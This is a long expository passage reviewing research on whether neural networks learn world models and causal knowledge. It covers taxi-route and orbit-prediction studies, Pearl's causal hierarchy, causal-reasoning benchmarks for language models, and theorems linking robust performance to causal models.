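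The harmful slips happen mostly on routes unlike those in training. Training routes started about 9 turns from their destination, while the routes used to reconstruct the map typically started 32 turns away. The worst cases came when the taxi had already made 60 turns and still had at least 20 to go. These situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. Removing the interfering signals reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

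This also explains the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations after each route. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 98% to 17%. The score seems to measure how difficult the rest of the ride is more than whether the network represents two routes to the same corner in the same way.

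I find this convincing as an account of the random-walk network. It also suggests why the control map looked better, since random mistakes differ from mistakes caused by confusing one intersection with another. But it doesn't defend the networks trained on shortest paths, whose performance collapsed after a single detour. An accurate map helps a system outperform the best humans only if the system can use it reliably.

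### Ellipses and forces

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling stones. A model that predicts orbits well might therefore have learned Kepler's geometry, Newton's law or something else.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were nearly perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from predicting that each planet stays where it is.

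The researchers developed the inductive-bias probe to find out what the network had learned. The probe uses fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further on a small new task, rather than reading activations. Many rules fit a small set of examples, so the way the network generalises from them shows which inputs it treats as alike.

In a simple version of the test, the researchers assigned 0 or 1 to each Othello board at random, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and tested it on other sequences. Move sequences that lead to the same board should get the same answer. Sequences that lead to different boards should not keep getting the same answer when the researchers repeat the procedure with new random assignments. For the orbits, the new tasks were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, which determine what happens next under Newton's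 laws. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

A second test asked for the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One of them made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). When the researchers gave the true states to a very simple prediction method and ran the same search on its output, the program found Newton's law every time.

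The strange formulas show that the predicted forces were wrong, but not that the network contains a law with cosines in it, because a search program will fit some formula to any set of bad predictions.

In the main simulation, a planet's mass also could not be inferred from its orbit, because the planets did not pull on each other and the sun barely moved. A heavy planet and a light one can follow exactly the same path, although the force on the heavy one is greater. As with the two hospitals whose files were identical, no amount of such data would reveal the difference. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies that had comparable masses and both visibly moved. The force law was still wrong, so the missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

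The researchers also tested three leading language models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 times and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented, and had to predict the remaining force values. Most of the answers were poor. These models could state Newton's law when asked, so knowing the law as text did not ensure that they applied it to unlabelled numbers.

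### Changing the training to recover the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how its builders set it up. The first problem was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token, so at the start of training, neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as any two words. Even after 20 billion tokens, the network had learned only roughly which intervals were close together, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

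Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors grew from step to step until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then predicted better than the networks that used tokens.

But the improved network still did not favour Newton's method. When it received up to 100 earlier positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from its activations (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers reduced the context length, the number of positions the network receives, to two, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

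The reason lies in the form of Newton's law. Over a short time step Δt, a planet moves approximately as follows:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the acceleration bends it toward the sun. A network given only two positions almost has to calculate something equivalent to the acceleration, but one given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

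This is a success, but a smaller one than recovering Newton's law from the original data. All of the simulated planets orbited a star of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. The evidence also comes from reading activations, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the earlier network had failed. They point out that a probe finds only what researchers already know to look for. In this case, the idea that two positions are enough came from people who knew the physics.

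### What separated success from failure

The training data mattered most in the games and the street maps. Networks trained on random moves learned the process much better than those trained on expert games or efficient routes. Random data include the results of actions that an expert player or an efficient driver would never choose, and a transition model has to cover those too. The random datasets were also much larger, which could explain some of the difference, but not all of it. The network trained on shortest paths with altered distances had far more parameters and about ten times as many training routes as the network trained on plain shortest paths, yet its compression score was lower.

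Architecture also made a difference, but the better one depended on the task. The orbit study by Vafa and colleagues included a simple world in which a marker on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary from step to step, treated sequences with the same end position alike much more often than a transformer did. The LSTM scored 0.78 and the transformer 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On Othello, the transformer scored higher.

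Different tests can give conflicting results on nearly the same system. A transformer trained on random Othello games passes the compression test almost perfectly, and editing its internal board changes its predictions correctly. But in the inductive-bias probe, a similar transformer was no better at treating identical boards alike than one that had never learned to predict moves, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. It tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves, presumably because it could predict legal moves without distinguishing them.

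Even so, after fine-tuning to say which colour had more discs on the board, the same transformer was correct 96% of the time, against 75% for the untrained one. It had clearly learned a lot about the board that was useful for the new task. A low score on the inductive-bias probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation of the state.

For planets, the training objective favoured the shallower method. The network that fitted ellipses to 100 positions predicted more accurately than the one that computed forces from two positions, because a long record averages out noise. If a comet struck a planet and changed its course, the force-based network could probably predict the new orbit from the next two positions, while the other might go on fitting an ellipse to positions from before the collision. Training on records of undisturbed planets doesn't penalise this mistake,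 because it never occurs there.

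## Learning cause and effect from recorded data

The comet is one example of a problem that comes up whenever a system learns from records and people then ask what will happen if they change something. Better networks, better training or greater intelligence cannot always solve it, because the records don't contain the answers to some causal questions.

### What observation leaves open

Suppose that two variables, X and Y, are each 0 or 1 with equal chance and agree 90% of the time. A long record of them would look like this:

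| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 45% | 5% |
| X = 1 | 5% | 45% |

X may cause Y. In that case, a coin toss sets X, and Y then copies it 90% of the time, like a lamp with an unreliable switch. But the table would be exactly the same if Y were the cause, with the coin toss setting Y and X copying it 90% of the time.

They differ once somebody sets X to 1 by hand. Pressing the switch turns on the lamp 90% of the time, but setting off the alarm produces no smoke, so the chance of smoke stays at 50%:

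If X causes Y: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9

If Y causes X: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5

Given X = 1, the correct prediction for Y is 90% in both cases. Another million rows of the table would confirm that figure but would not help answer the causal question.

The table does show that if X is set to 1 in every case, the probability that Y = 1 will be between 45% and 95%. Half of the cases already have X = 1, and the intervention changes nothing for them, so the 45% of all cases with X = 1 and Y = 1 keep Y = 1. In the half with X = 0, Y could then be 1 in all of the cases, none of them or any share in between. If hidden common causes are possible, observation alone cannot narrow the 45% to 95% range.

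The causal hierarchy theorem generalises the example. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a system as a set of rules, each of which computes one variable from other variables and hidden background factors. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value. A complete set of rules determines the answers to questions at all three of Pearl's levels: observing, intervening and imagining what would have happened otherwise. By the theorem, the answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the next. "Almost never" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution over systems has zero probability of being an exception.

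*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also points out that observations alone never determine the effects of interventions. For every system, the proof constructs a rival that looks the same to observers but responds differently to interventions. If some variables in the original system are related, the rival has a single hidden factor that sets all of them at once, with the same probabilities as in the original records. No variable in the rival depends on any other, so setting one has no effect on another.

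If the variables in the original are unrelated, the rival needs an influence that never shows up in the recorded data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two hidden coin tosses for each patient. In the original system, the first coin decides who receives a treatment and the second decides who recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the rival, patients receive the treatment if their two coins match, and they recover if the first coin shows heads. The treatment would also cure patients with tails on the first coin and heads on the second, but they never get it because their coins don't match. In both systems, half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recover. Treating everybody would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the original and raise it to 75% in the rival.

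*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a description of fixed length can answer every observational question, however many variables there are, but the description needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. This is a worst case, but it shows that excellent prediction can require almost none of the knowledge needed for interventions.

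Bareinboim and colleagues add that neither more data nor more computing power removes this limit, so it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a statistician. Having goals would not help, because an agent with only the table could learn no more about whether X causes Y than a predictor could, however much it wanted to know. Agents often know more about causes because they can act and observe the result.

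### Assumptions from outside the data

Causal conclusions from observation need assumptions that the data don't supply, though sometimes modest ones are enough. Suppose a lawn gets wet only from rain or from a sprinkler on a timer. Rain and the sprinkler are unrelated overall, but they are related on days when the lawn is wet, because if the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. If wetness caused both, or if one affected the other through wetness, they would normally be related overall. The pattern therefore suggests that both affect the lawn.

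This inference assumes no hidden common causes and no two influences that exactly cancel each other. The Peter–Clark algorithm, a standard method for finding causal structure, applies such reasoning to many variables. It can't tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X in the table above, because there is no third variable to compare them with.

A neural network can acquire causal assumptions from simulated problems. Do-PFN and CausalPFN, both from 2025, are transformers trained this way. A program generates random causal systems. For each system, it produces a table of observations and computes the effect of an intervention, which is easy because it has the system's rules. The network learns to predict the effect from the table by ordinary supervised learning, but the correct answers come from simulated interventions, which a purely observational dataset would lack. The trained network can estimate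 an effect from a real table without further training.

X and Y show where the causal knowledge comes from. Among the invented systems that produce their table, suppose X is the cause in half and Y in the other half. The network then has the lowest expected penalty if it answers

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

This figure is a sensible compromise, but it is wrong in both kinds of system. If the developers had chosen the systems so that X was the cause in 90% of them, the best answer would be 0.86, even though the data would be the same.

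CausalPFN was trained on simulated systems in which no hidden factor affects both the treatment and the outcome once the recorded variables are taken into account. In the earlier hospital example, doctors gave a useful treatment mainly to severely ill patients. If the files list severity, a network trained on such systems can learn to correct for it. If the files omit severity, the network will probably treat the raw recovery rates as effects and so count the useful treatment as harmful. Do-PFN was trained on a wider range of systems, including some with hidden common causes. Its answer for the incomplete files should therefore be less one-sided, but it would still depend on how often each kind of system occurred in the simulations.

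Neither network has a goal, but both can estimate effects well when their developers' assumptions are true of the case being studied. Human statisticians also need such assumptions, but they can ask the doctors how they chose which patients to treat.

### Text that reports experiments

A language model can learn causal assumptions from what people have written. A manual may say that the switch controls the lamp, and an article may report that researchers set X to 1 a hundred times and found Y = 1 in 90 cases. Either sentence would distinguish between the two mechanisms, which a million more rows of the table could not do.

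Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the theorem. Their example is that air gets colder with altitude. A person could learn this by collecting measurements from many towns and mountains and fitting a causal model to them, or by reading the Wikipedia article that states it. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, so a model can answer a question about this correctly without having processed any measurements.

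Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when language models answer causal questions correctly, it is because causal facts occur in text in regular patterns, which the models learn as they learn any others. On this view, a model recites causal knowledge like a parrot. They associate understanding with learning from measurements, and argue that reading text about the same facts lacks this understanding.

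But according to the theorem, a list of altitudes and temperatures is compatible with altitude affecting temperature or temperature affecting altitude. Zečević and colleagues suggest fitting a model that assumes straight-line relationships and random variation that does not follow a bell curve. These assumptions make it possible to determine the direction, so even someone who studies the measurements relies on information from outside them.

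If knowledge from reading could not amount to understanding, most experts would understand very little of their own fields. A cardiologist, for example, usually knows that a drug lowers blood pressure because she has read about the trials, not because she ran them. *Causal Parrots* proposes a formal criterion that is more generous than its title suggests. A model is causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right causal fact, wherever that fact came from.

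This criterion is also too generous in another way, because a lookup table would meet it for every question in the table. A better test is whether a system can handle cases that nobody has described to it. Someone who understands the altitude example knows that heating a mountain village won't reduce its altitude, and can work out that a thermometer in a heated cable car won't show the drop in temperature until somebody takes it outside. A system that had stored only the sentence "temperature falls with altitude" could do neither. Understanding differs from reciting in how far the knowledge extends to new cases, and researchers can test this without settling how the system acquired the knowledge.

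The previous section gave good evidence that language models can parrot what they have read. Leading models of 2025 could state Newton's law of gravity but mostly failed to apply it to unlabelled numbers. Zečević and colleagues are also right that text contains false causal claims, so a model that learns from it will sometimes repeat them.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that an experiment's results still come from an intervention, even when a model only reads about them. They also show in a small simulated world how language can resolve an ambiguity in the data. Networks learned to imitate an expert that picked up the one object in a room that differed from the others. In training, that object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the data could not show which of these mattered. Some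 networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned the shape. When the researchers later offered three objects, each unique in only one respect, these networks consistently chose the one with the unique shape, while networks that had learned explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

The same experiment shows the weakness of learning causes from text. The networks followed whichever explanation they had received, and their training data contained nothing that could have revealed a false one. A language model has more protection, since human writing contains many independent reports that would be hard to fake consistently. That protection depends on most of the reports being honest, as it does for people.

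### Testing language models on new causal problems

Language models are hard to test on causal reasoning because they may answer a question about smoking and cancer from memory. In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues published Corr2Cause, a test in which the variables are only letters. Each question states which variables are related and which are not, sometimes with others held fixed, and proposes a causal claim. The model has to say whether the claim holds in every causal structure that fits the statements. For example, if A and B are unrelated but C is related to both, then A causes C, by the same reasoning as for the rain and the lawn.

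Only about 15% of the claims hold, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 85% of the time. The main measure is therefore the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true claims it finds. Random guessing scores about 20 out of 100, and GPT-4 scored only 29.

Jin and colleagues also trained models on questions of this kind, which raised the models' scores sharply. But RoBERTa's score fell from 95 to 55 when the researchers paraphrased the questions, and GPT-3's fell from 86 to 47 when they renamed the variables. Neither change affected the reasoning required, so the models had evidently learned the phrasing of the questions.

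Newer models do much better. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 with a single prompt and 84 when the researchers split the problem into four prompts and used a program to pass each result to the next. With four prompts, 91% of its "yes" answers were correct, and it found 78% of the true claims.

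These prompts spelled out the Peter–Clark algorithm, so the models only had to follow it and didn't have to find a method themselves. That makes the comparison with GPT-4 less impressive than it looks from the scores. Corr2Cause is also available online, so newer models may have seen some of the questions during training.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) deals with the second problem by generating new questions. A program draws a causal system at random and simulates data from it. A language model then writes a story describing the system, and automatic checks compare the story with the system. The model under test receives the story and the data, and can write and run programs but has no internet access. It may have to estimate an effect, decide which variables to correct for, or say what would have happened if something had been different. When the story and data aren't enough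 to answer a question, the correct response is to abstain.

One of the stories is about farmers who receive a subsidy for irrigation. The subsidy and the permeability of the soil both affect whether they irrigate. Irrigation increases erosion, but permeability also affects erosion directly. Nobody has measured permeability, so it is a hidden common cause, and comparing irrigated fields with dry ones gives the wrong estimate of irrigation's effect on erosion.

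Leban and colleagues also checked for memorised answers by changing the stories and variable names but not the underlying problems, and performance stayed stable. They ran twelve models three times on two exams. The table shows the share of right-or-wrong questions that some of the models answered correctly in all three runs.

| Model | Realistic exam (34 questions) | Hard exam (97 questions) |
|---|---|---|
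| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% | 81% |
| GLM 5.3 | 65% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 41% | 32% |

Safety refusals affected Claude Fable 5.1's results on the realistic exam, and the researchers removed problems that triggered refusals from the hard exam. GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable model on these questions in both exams, but it came fourth overall on the hard exam. That exam also graded numerical estimates, and GPT-6 Astra was poor at stating how uncertain its estimates were.

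Every model could work out the causal structure from the story almost perfectly, but they differed in deciding whether that structure allowed an answer. Even models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. Their most common error was claiming that an effect could be determined from the data when it could not, usually because the story included something like the irrigation subsidy.

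The mistake is understandable. The subsidy affects erosion only by changing how much farmers irrigate, and economists often use such a variable, called an instrument, to estimate an effect despite hidden common causes. But to get the average effect over all fields, they need a further assumption, such as that irrigation causes the same amount of erosion on every field. The story included no such assumption. A model that adds one without mentioning it gives a definite answer when the information supports only a range, like the 45% to 95% for X and Y.

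This is a serious fault in a machine meant to answer every factual question, because a government that asked about its irrigation policy could not tell which answers rested on the data. The numerical estimates had a similar weakness. Leban and colleagues asked for ranges that would contain the true effect 95% of the time, but every model's ranges contained it less often than that. In three quarters of the misses, the range was centred on the right value but too narrow.

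GPT-6 Astra's results are still hard to explain as recitation. The problems were new, so no text could have contained the answers, and changing the stories made little difference to the results. But the exams describe the causal structure in words, so they test whether a model can use causal assumptions, not whether it can discover them. The models tested were also not base models, so the results do not show that next-word prediction alone would produce the same skill.

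### A network that learned to experiment

If someone can run experiments, a system can start without the causal facts, as long as it can choose the right experiments and use their results. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to do this from records of somebody else's experiments.

The researchers simulated systems of five variables, A to E. Each system had its own causal links, with random strengths and noise. An expert program first set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and observed what happened to the rest. Then it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action given the causal links it had found. The researchers recorded a very large number of these episodes and trained a transformer to predict the expert's actions. The transformer received no reward during training and had no influence on the records, so it learned passively,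 as a language model does from text.

In all the training systems, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, though the two could still be correlated because of common causes. For the test, the researchers built systems in which E depended most strongly on D, and let the network carry out its own experiments. The network had a separate input and separate actions for each of the five variables, and nothing in its design marked them as interchangeable, so it could not simply apply what it had learned about A and B to D and E.

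The network still found the new link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. It did so both when D was the best variable to set and when a better variable affected E through D.

By the time the network has to increase E, it has already tried setting each variable once, so it might just repeat whatever raised E most. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with this shortcut and three others. One picked the experiment that had changed E most, in either direction, and reversed the action if E had fallen. The other two relied on correlations. The network's choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched any of the shortcuts.

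In the simulation, negative values shrink to a fifth of their size, which can make a shortcut fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that E is 1.5 times D, apart from noise. Setting D to −4 would lower E to −6 without the shrinking, but E falls only to −1.2. If setting B to 4 raises E to 3, the shortcut picks B because it produced the largest change, even though setting D to 4 would have raised E to 6. To choose D, the network has to work out the result of an action it hasn't tried. When the researchers removed the shrinking, the shortcuts came closer to the expert, as this explanation would predict.

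A further experiment confirmed that the network needed to intervene. Other networks that could only watch the variables during the first phase, in both training and testing, did much worse, although watching still helped. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the original network learned how to experiment from the training records but got its information about D and E from its own interventions.

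Variety in the records mattered a great deal. The training systems had 1,277 different causal structures. When the researchers reduced the number to 428, the network still handled some new links, but with 195 it did poorly. Similarly, for board games and street maps, networks trained on random moves learned the rules better than those trained on expert play.

The network also learned to skip irrelevant experiments. In a version with ten variables, a signal marked the five that mattered. The network tested each of those once and ignored the rest, even when that set of five had never occurred in training.

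Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. Its results are therefore more direct evidence about pure predictors than those of the reasoning models. The model played a text version of the game with unique objects. In each round, one of three properties (colour, shape or texture) secretly determined which object earned a reward. The player could first make an object unique in one property at a time and see whether choosing it earned the reward. In the final trial, each of three objects was unique in a different property, and the player had to pick the one that would earn the reward.

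Chinchilla's prompt contained four example games, in which the rewarded property was always one of the same two. In the test, it was the third. The researchers repeated this with each property left out in turn. Chinchilla usually chose correctly if the examples explained the result of each experiment or gave the reasoning behind the final choice, and it was most reliable if they did both. Given such examples, it wrote its own explanations or reasoning during the test. When the examples included neither, it still played fairly well if the rewarded property was one of the two familiar ones, but it could not extend the strategy to the new one.

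The results depended on the examples in the prompt. For each condition, the researchers tried ten sets of examples and kept the one that worked best on the familiar properties. Chinchilla did much worse with texture as the new property when the player in the examples stopped experimenting after finding the answer. Tests always followed the order colour, shape, texture, so these examples never showed a test of texture or more than one failed experiment.

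Chinchilla had evidently learned something from text about how to experiment, but it needed a person to set up the game, write the examples and define the possible experiments. It also dates from 2022, so its failures are weak evidence of what a larger base model could do.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several limits in their study. The causal systems were small and contained no loops like the one in an economy, where prices affect wages and wages affect prices. The networks also had only ten possible actions to choose from, two settings for each of five variables, and the expert's routine covered every variable. A biologist looking for the cause of a disease, by contrast, may have thousands of genes to consider and enough money for only a few dozen experiments. She has to decide which variables are worth measuring before she can test any of them, and there is no expert program for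 a network to copy. The researchers also expect systems that learn by acting to develop more robust strategies than systems that learn only from records.

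## What success under changed conditions proves

The experiments so far looked for causal knowledge by testing systems on particular problems. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead prove that a system must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if it keeps performing well when someone changes them in many different ways. This holds however its developers trained or designed it.

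A well-known precursor to this idea is the "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem only guarantees that one of the best regulators follows a fixed rule for responding to the system's state, and that rule could be trivial. This is much weaker than what people often take the theorem to mean, which is that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

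### The three theorems

The setting has three kinds of variable. Chance variables describe the environment, and some may be hidden from the system. The decision is the system's output. The utility is a score that depends on the decision and the environment, for example one point for a correct guess.

Richens and Everitt represent a change in the environment, or shift, as a "local intervention", which replaces a variable's value using a rule that depends only on that value. For example, an intervention could set a variable to 1, swap its 0s and 1s, or add five degrees to every temperature. They also allow mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another otherwise. The system learns which shift has occurred and then follows a policy, a rule that turns its observations into a decision. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible expected score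 under that shift.

Theorem 1 covers systems with no regret under any shift. If σ stands for a shift and π*(σ) for the best policy under it, then

π*(σ) for every σ determines G and P

Here G is the graph showing which variables directly affect which, and P gives the probability of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. Together they make up the causal model, which includes every variable that affects the score, even those that affect it only because the system observes them.

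Theorem 2 allows some regret. Suppose the expected score is never more than δ below the best possible. Someone who knows the system's policies can then reconstruct probabilities P′ that are close to the true ones:

|P′(value, given its causes) − P(value, given its causes)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error limit γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and for small δ it grows in proportion to δ. The reconstruction may miss weak causal links, but it never adds links that don't exist.

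Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone with the exact causal model can work out the best policy under every shift, and if the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error. This holds for any score that depends on the variables in the model, so a causal model learned for one task is also enough for other tasks in the same environment.

Richens and Everitt illustrate the theorems with a doctor who uses patients' symptoms and medical histories to sort them by risk. The hospital moves her to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't relearn her job by making random decisions and seeing what happens to the patients. To assess patients well on this ward and on wards with other treatments, she must know roughly how each treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. A medical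 AI that performed as well under the same conditions would need the same knowledge.

### How a guess reveals a probability

The proof gives a procedure for working out the causal model from the system's decisions. Suppose a system guesses whether Y will be 0 or 1 and earns a point if it is right. X causes Y, as in one of the two mechanisms in the previous section, and Y = 1 with probability 0.9 when X is set to 1. An observer doesn't know this probability and wants to find it from the guesses alone.

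The observer sets X to 1 with probability q and otherwise forces Y to be 0. The system receives the value of q but doesn't see which of the two happened. The chances of a correct guess are:

Guessing 1: 0.9 × q

Guessing 0: 1 − 0.9 × q

The best guess is 0 when q is small and 1 when q is close to 1. The two guesses are equally good at q = 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The observer therefore tries many values of q, finds where the guess switches, and divides 0.5 by that value to get 0.9. If Y caused X instead, setting X would leave the probability that Y = 1 at 0.5, so guessing 1 would never be better than guessing 0. The observer can thus use the guesses to distinguish two mechanisms that nobody could distinguish from a record of X and Y.

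The observer can then work backwards to more distant causes. Suppose another variable, W, affects Y only through X, and the observer already knows that Y = 1 has a probability of 0.9 when X is 1 and 0.1 when X is 0. The observer repeats the procedure with W set to 1, and the guess now switches at about 0.676, which means that Y = 1 has a probability of 0.74. If r is the probability that W = 1 leads to X = 1, then

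0.9 × r + 0.1 × (1 − r) = 0.74

so r is 0.8. The observer has found out how W affects X without ever seeing X.

Regret makes the results less precise. Suppose the system's chance of being right can be up to five percentage points below the best possible. In the first example, its guess could switch at any point between about 0.53 and 0.58, and the observer's estimate could be anywhere between 0.86 and 0.95. The observer might miss another variable that raised the probability from 0.90 to 0.92.

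Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes/no decision and two hidden yes/no variables, one of which affected the other. The simulated system made the better decision unless the worse one was within the permitted regret, in which case it picked one at random. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected score between the two decisions before the shift, the procedure still found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

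This is good evidence that the procedure tolerates fairly careless decisions, at least in very small environments. But the researchers computed the decisions from the true causal model rather than training a system to make them, so the simulation doesn't show whether any trained system is robust enough for the theorem to apply.

### Why the theorem covers pure predictors

The theorem applies to systems that only predict, despite the word "agents" in the paper's title. The proof covers "unmediated" tasks, in which the decision doesn't affect any part of the environment that the score depends on. Standard examples are classification and regression (predicting a number), and weather forecasting also qualifies.

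The proof also doesn't require the system to want a high score. It treats a system as a mapping from shifts to policies, and the score can be an ordinary training penalty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which Richens and Everitt co-wrote, uses the same definition of an agent and states that its own results apply equally to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI.

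The observer's work is easier if the predictor outputs probabilities. If it is accurate under every shift, the observer can specify that someone has set X to 1 and read off the probability, 90%. Surprisingly, the theorem shows that a series of guesses without probabilities contains the same information.

Next-word prediction on existing text is also unmediated. The proof doesn't cover some other uses of a predictor, such as publishing forecasts of share prices or running a language model in a loop on its own output.

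The theorem also implies that some prediction tasks require causal knowledge, even when this isn't obvious. Training on the previous section's table of X and Y can't guarantee a correct prediction of Y after someone sets X to 1, because the table doesn't show which variable causes the other. To get this prediction right reliably, a predictor would need causal information from elsewhere.

A predictor can sometimes infer the causal direction using unlabelled data from the changed environment. Suppose someone sets Y to 1 in every case, and the predictor receives only the new values of X. If Y causes X, 90% of these values will be 1, but if X causes Y, only half of them will be, as before.

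### How much robustness the theorem requires

The main theorems apply only to systems that do well under every mixture of local interventions, including those on hidden variables. With ten yes/no variables, an intervention can leave each one unchanged, flip it, or fix it at 0 or 1, which gives more than a million combinations before any mixing. The proof uses only a fraction of them, but no real doctor or AI system has passed anything like this test.

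Richens and Everitt expect that a system that can handle fewer shifts must still have learned part of the causal model. This seems likely because the procedure recovers the model one probability at a time, but they didn't prove how much a given set of shifts would reveal.

Good performance under familiar conditions therefore proves very little, as with the weather models trained without strong cyclones. Failure doesn't prove that a system has learned nothing about how its world works, since the Manhattan random-walk network took illegal turns even though its internal map was accurate. When a system fails under some shifts, the theorem doesn't establish what it has learned.

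The system also has to know which shift has occurred. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI weather reporter that learns its wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its score depends on the actual weather, a robust system will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from temperature and rainfall. An essay on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that this setup is unnatural because real agents have to detect changes with senses that are themselves part of the world, while the theorem's agent receives information about the change directly, as if from outside.

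Richens and Everitt have a partial answer. A system that performs well without being told about a shift could perform equally well when told, by ignoring the information. Performing well without being told therefore requires at least as much knowledge as performing well when told. But this helps only if such systems exist. A system that guesses Y without any observations or information about the shift has to use the same policy every time, and some shift will make that policy a bad one.

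*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes a planner that has to work out for itself what has changed. It assigns probabilities to both the current state of the world and the possible shifts, and updates them together after each observation. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that a standard family of planning methods still applies, but they also show that observations may not be enough to identify the shift.

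Their example is a fair coin that starts to show heads 75% of the time. Someone might be turning over half of the tails, or all of the tails and half of the heads. Both would give 75%, but with a coin that normally lands heads 90% of the time, the first would raise the share of heads to 95% and the second would lower it to 55%. A planner that had seen only the fair coin could not tell which to expect.

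Training may not produce a causal model, even if a system would benefit from one. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model, because a system can't generalise without one. But they add that the incentive doesn't help if the training data lack the necessary information. Even when the data contain it, their theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular network and training method will learn a causal model.

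### Whether the system contains a model

Richens and Everitt describe a robust system's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This means anyone who knows the policy under every shift can use it to answer any question about observations and interventions that they could answer with the causal model.

This implies little about what is inside the system, as a lookup table shows. Suppose a table lists the best guess for each value of q in the earlier example. The guesses are all 0s and 1s, and nothing in the table stands for X or for the probability 0.9. The observer can still work out the 0.9 from the value of q at which the guess changes. The table does no causal reasoning, though whoever compiled it must have had the causal information.

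The Alignment Forum essay therefore considers the term "world model" misleading. It compares the theorem with a result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, the person can be described as maximising a utility function. The person need not calculate utilities before choosing. The essay argues that robust behaviour similarly reveals which causal relations a system implicitly assumes, but not whether the system stores that knowledge in a separate part and consults it.

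The criticism is right about the term "world model", at least if a world model has to be something inside the system, but it doesn't weaken the theorem's claim about knowledge. A system that gives the right answer after every change has the causal information in some form. That form may not matter to a person who wants correct answers, but it matters a great deal to researchers who want to understand or modify the system. They need experiments like the edits to the Othello networks' internal boards.

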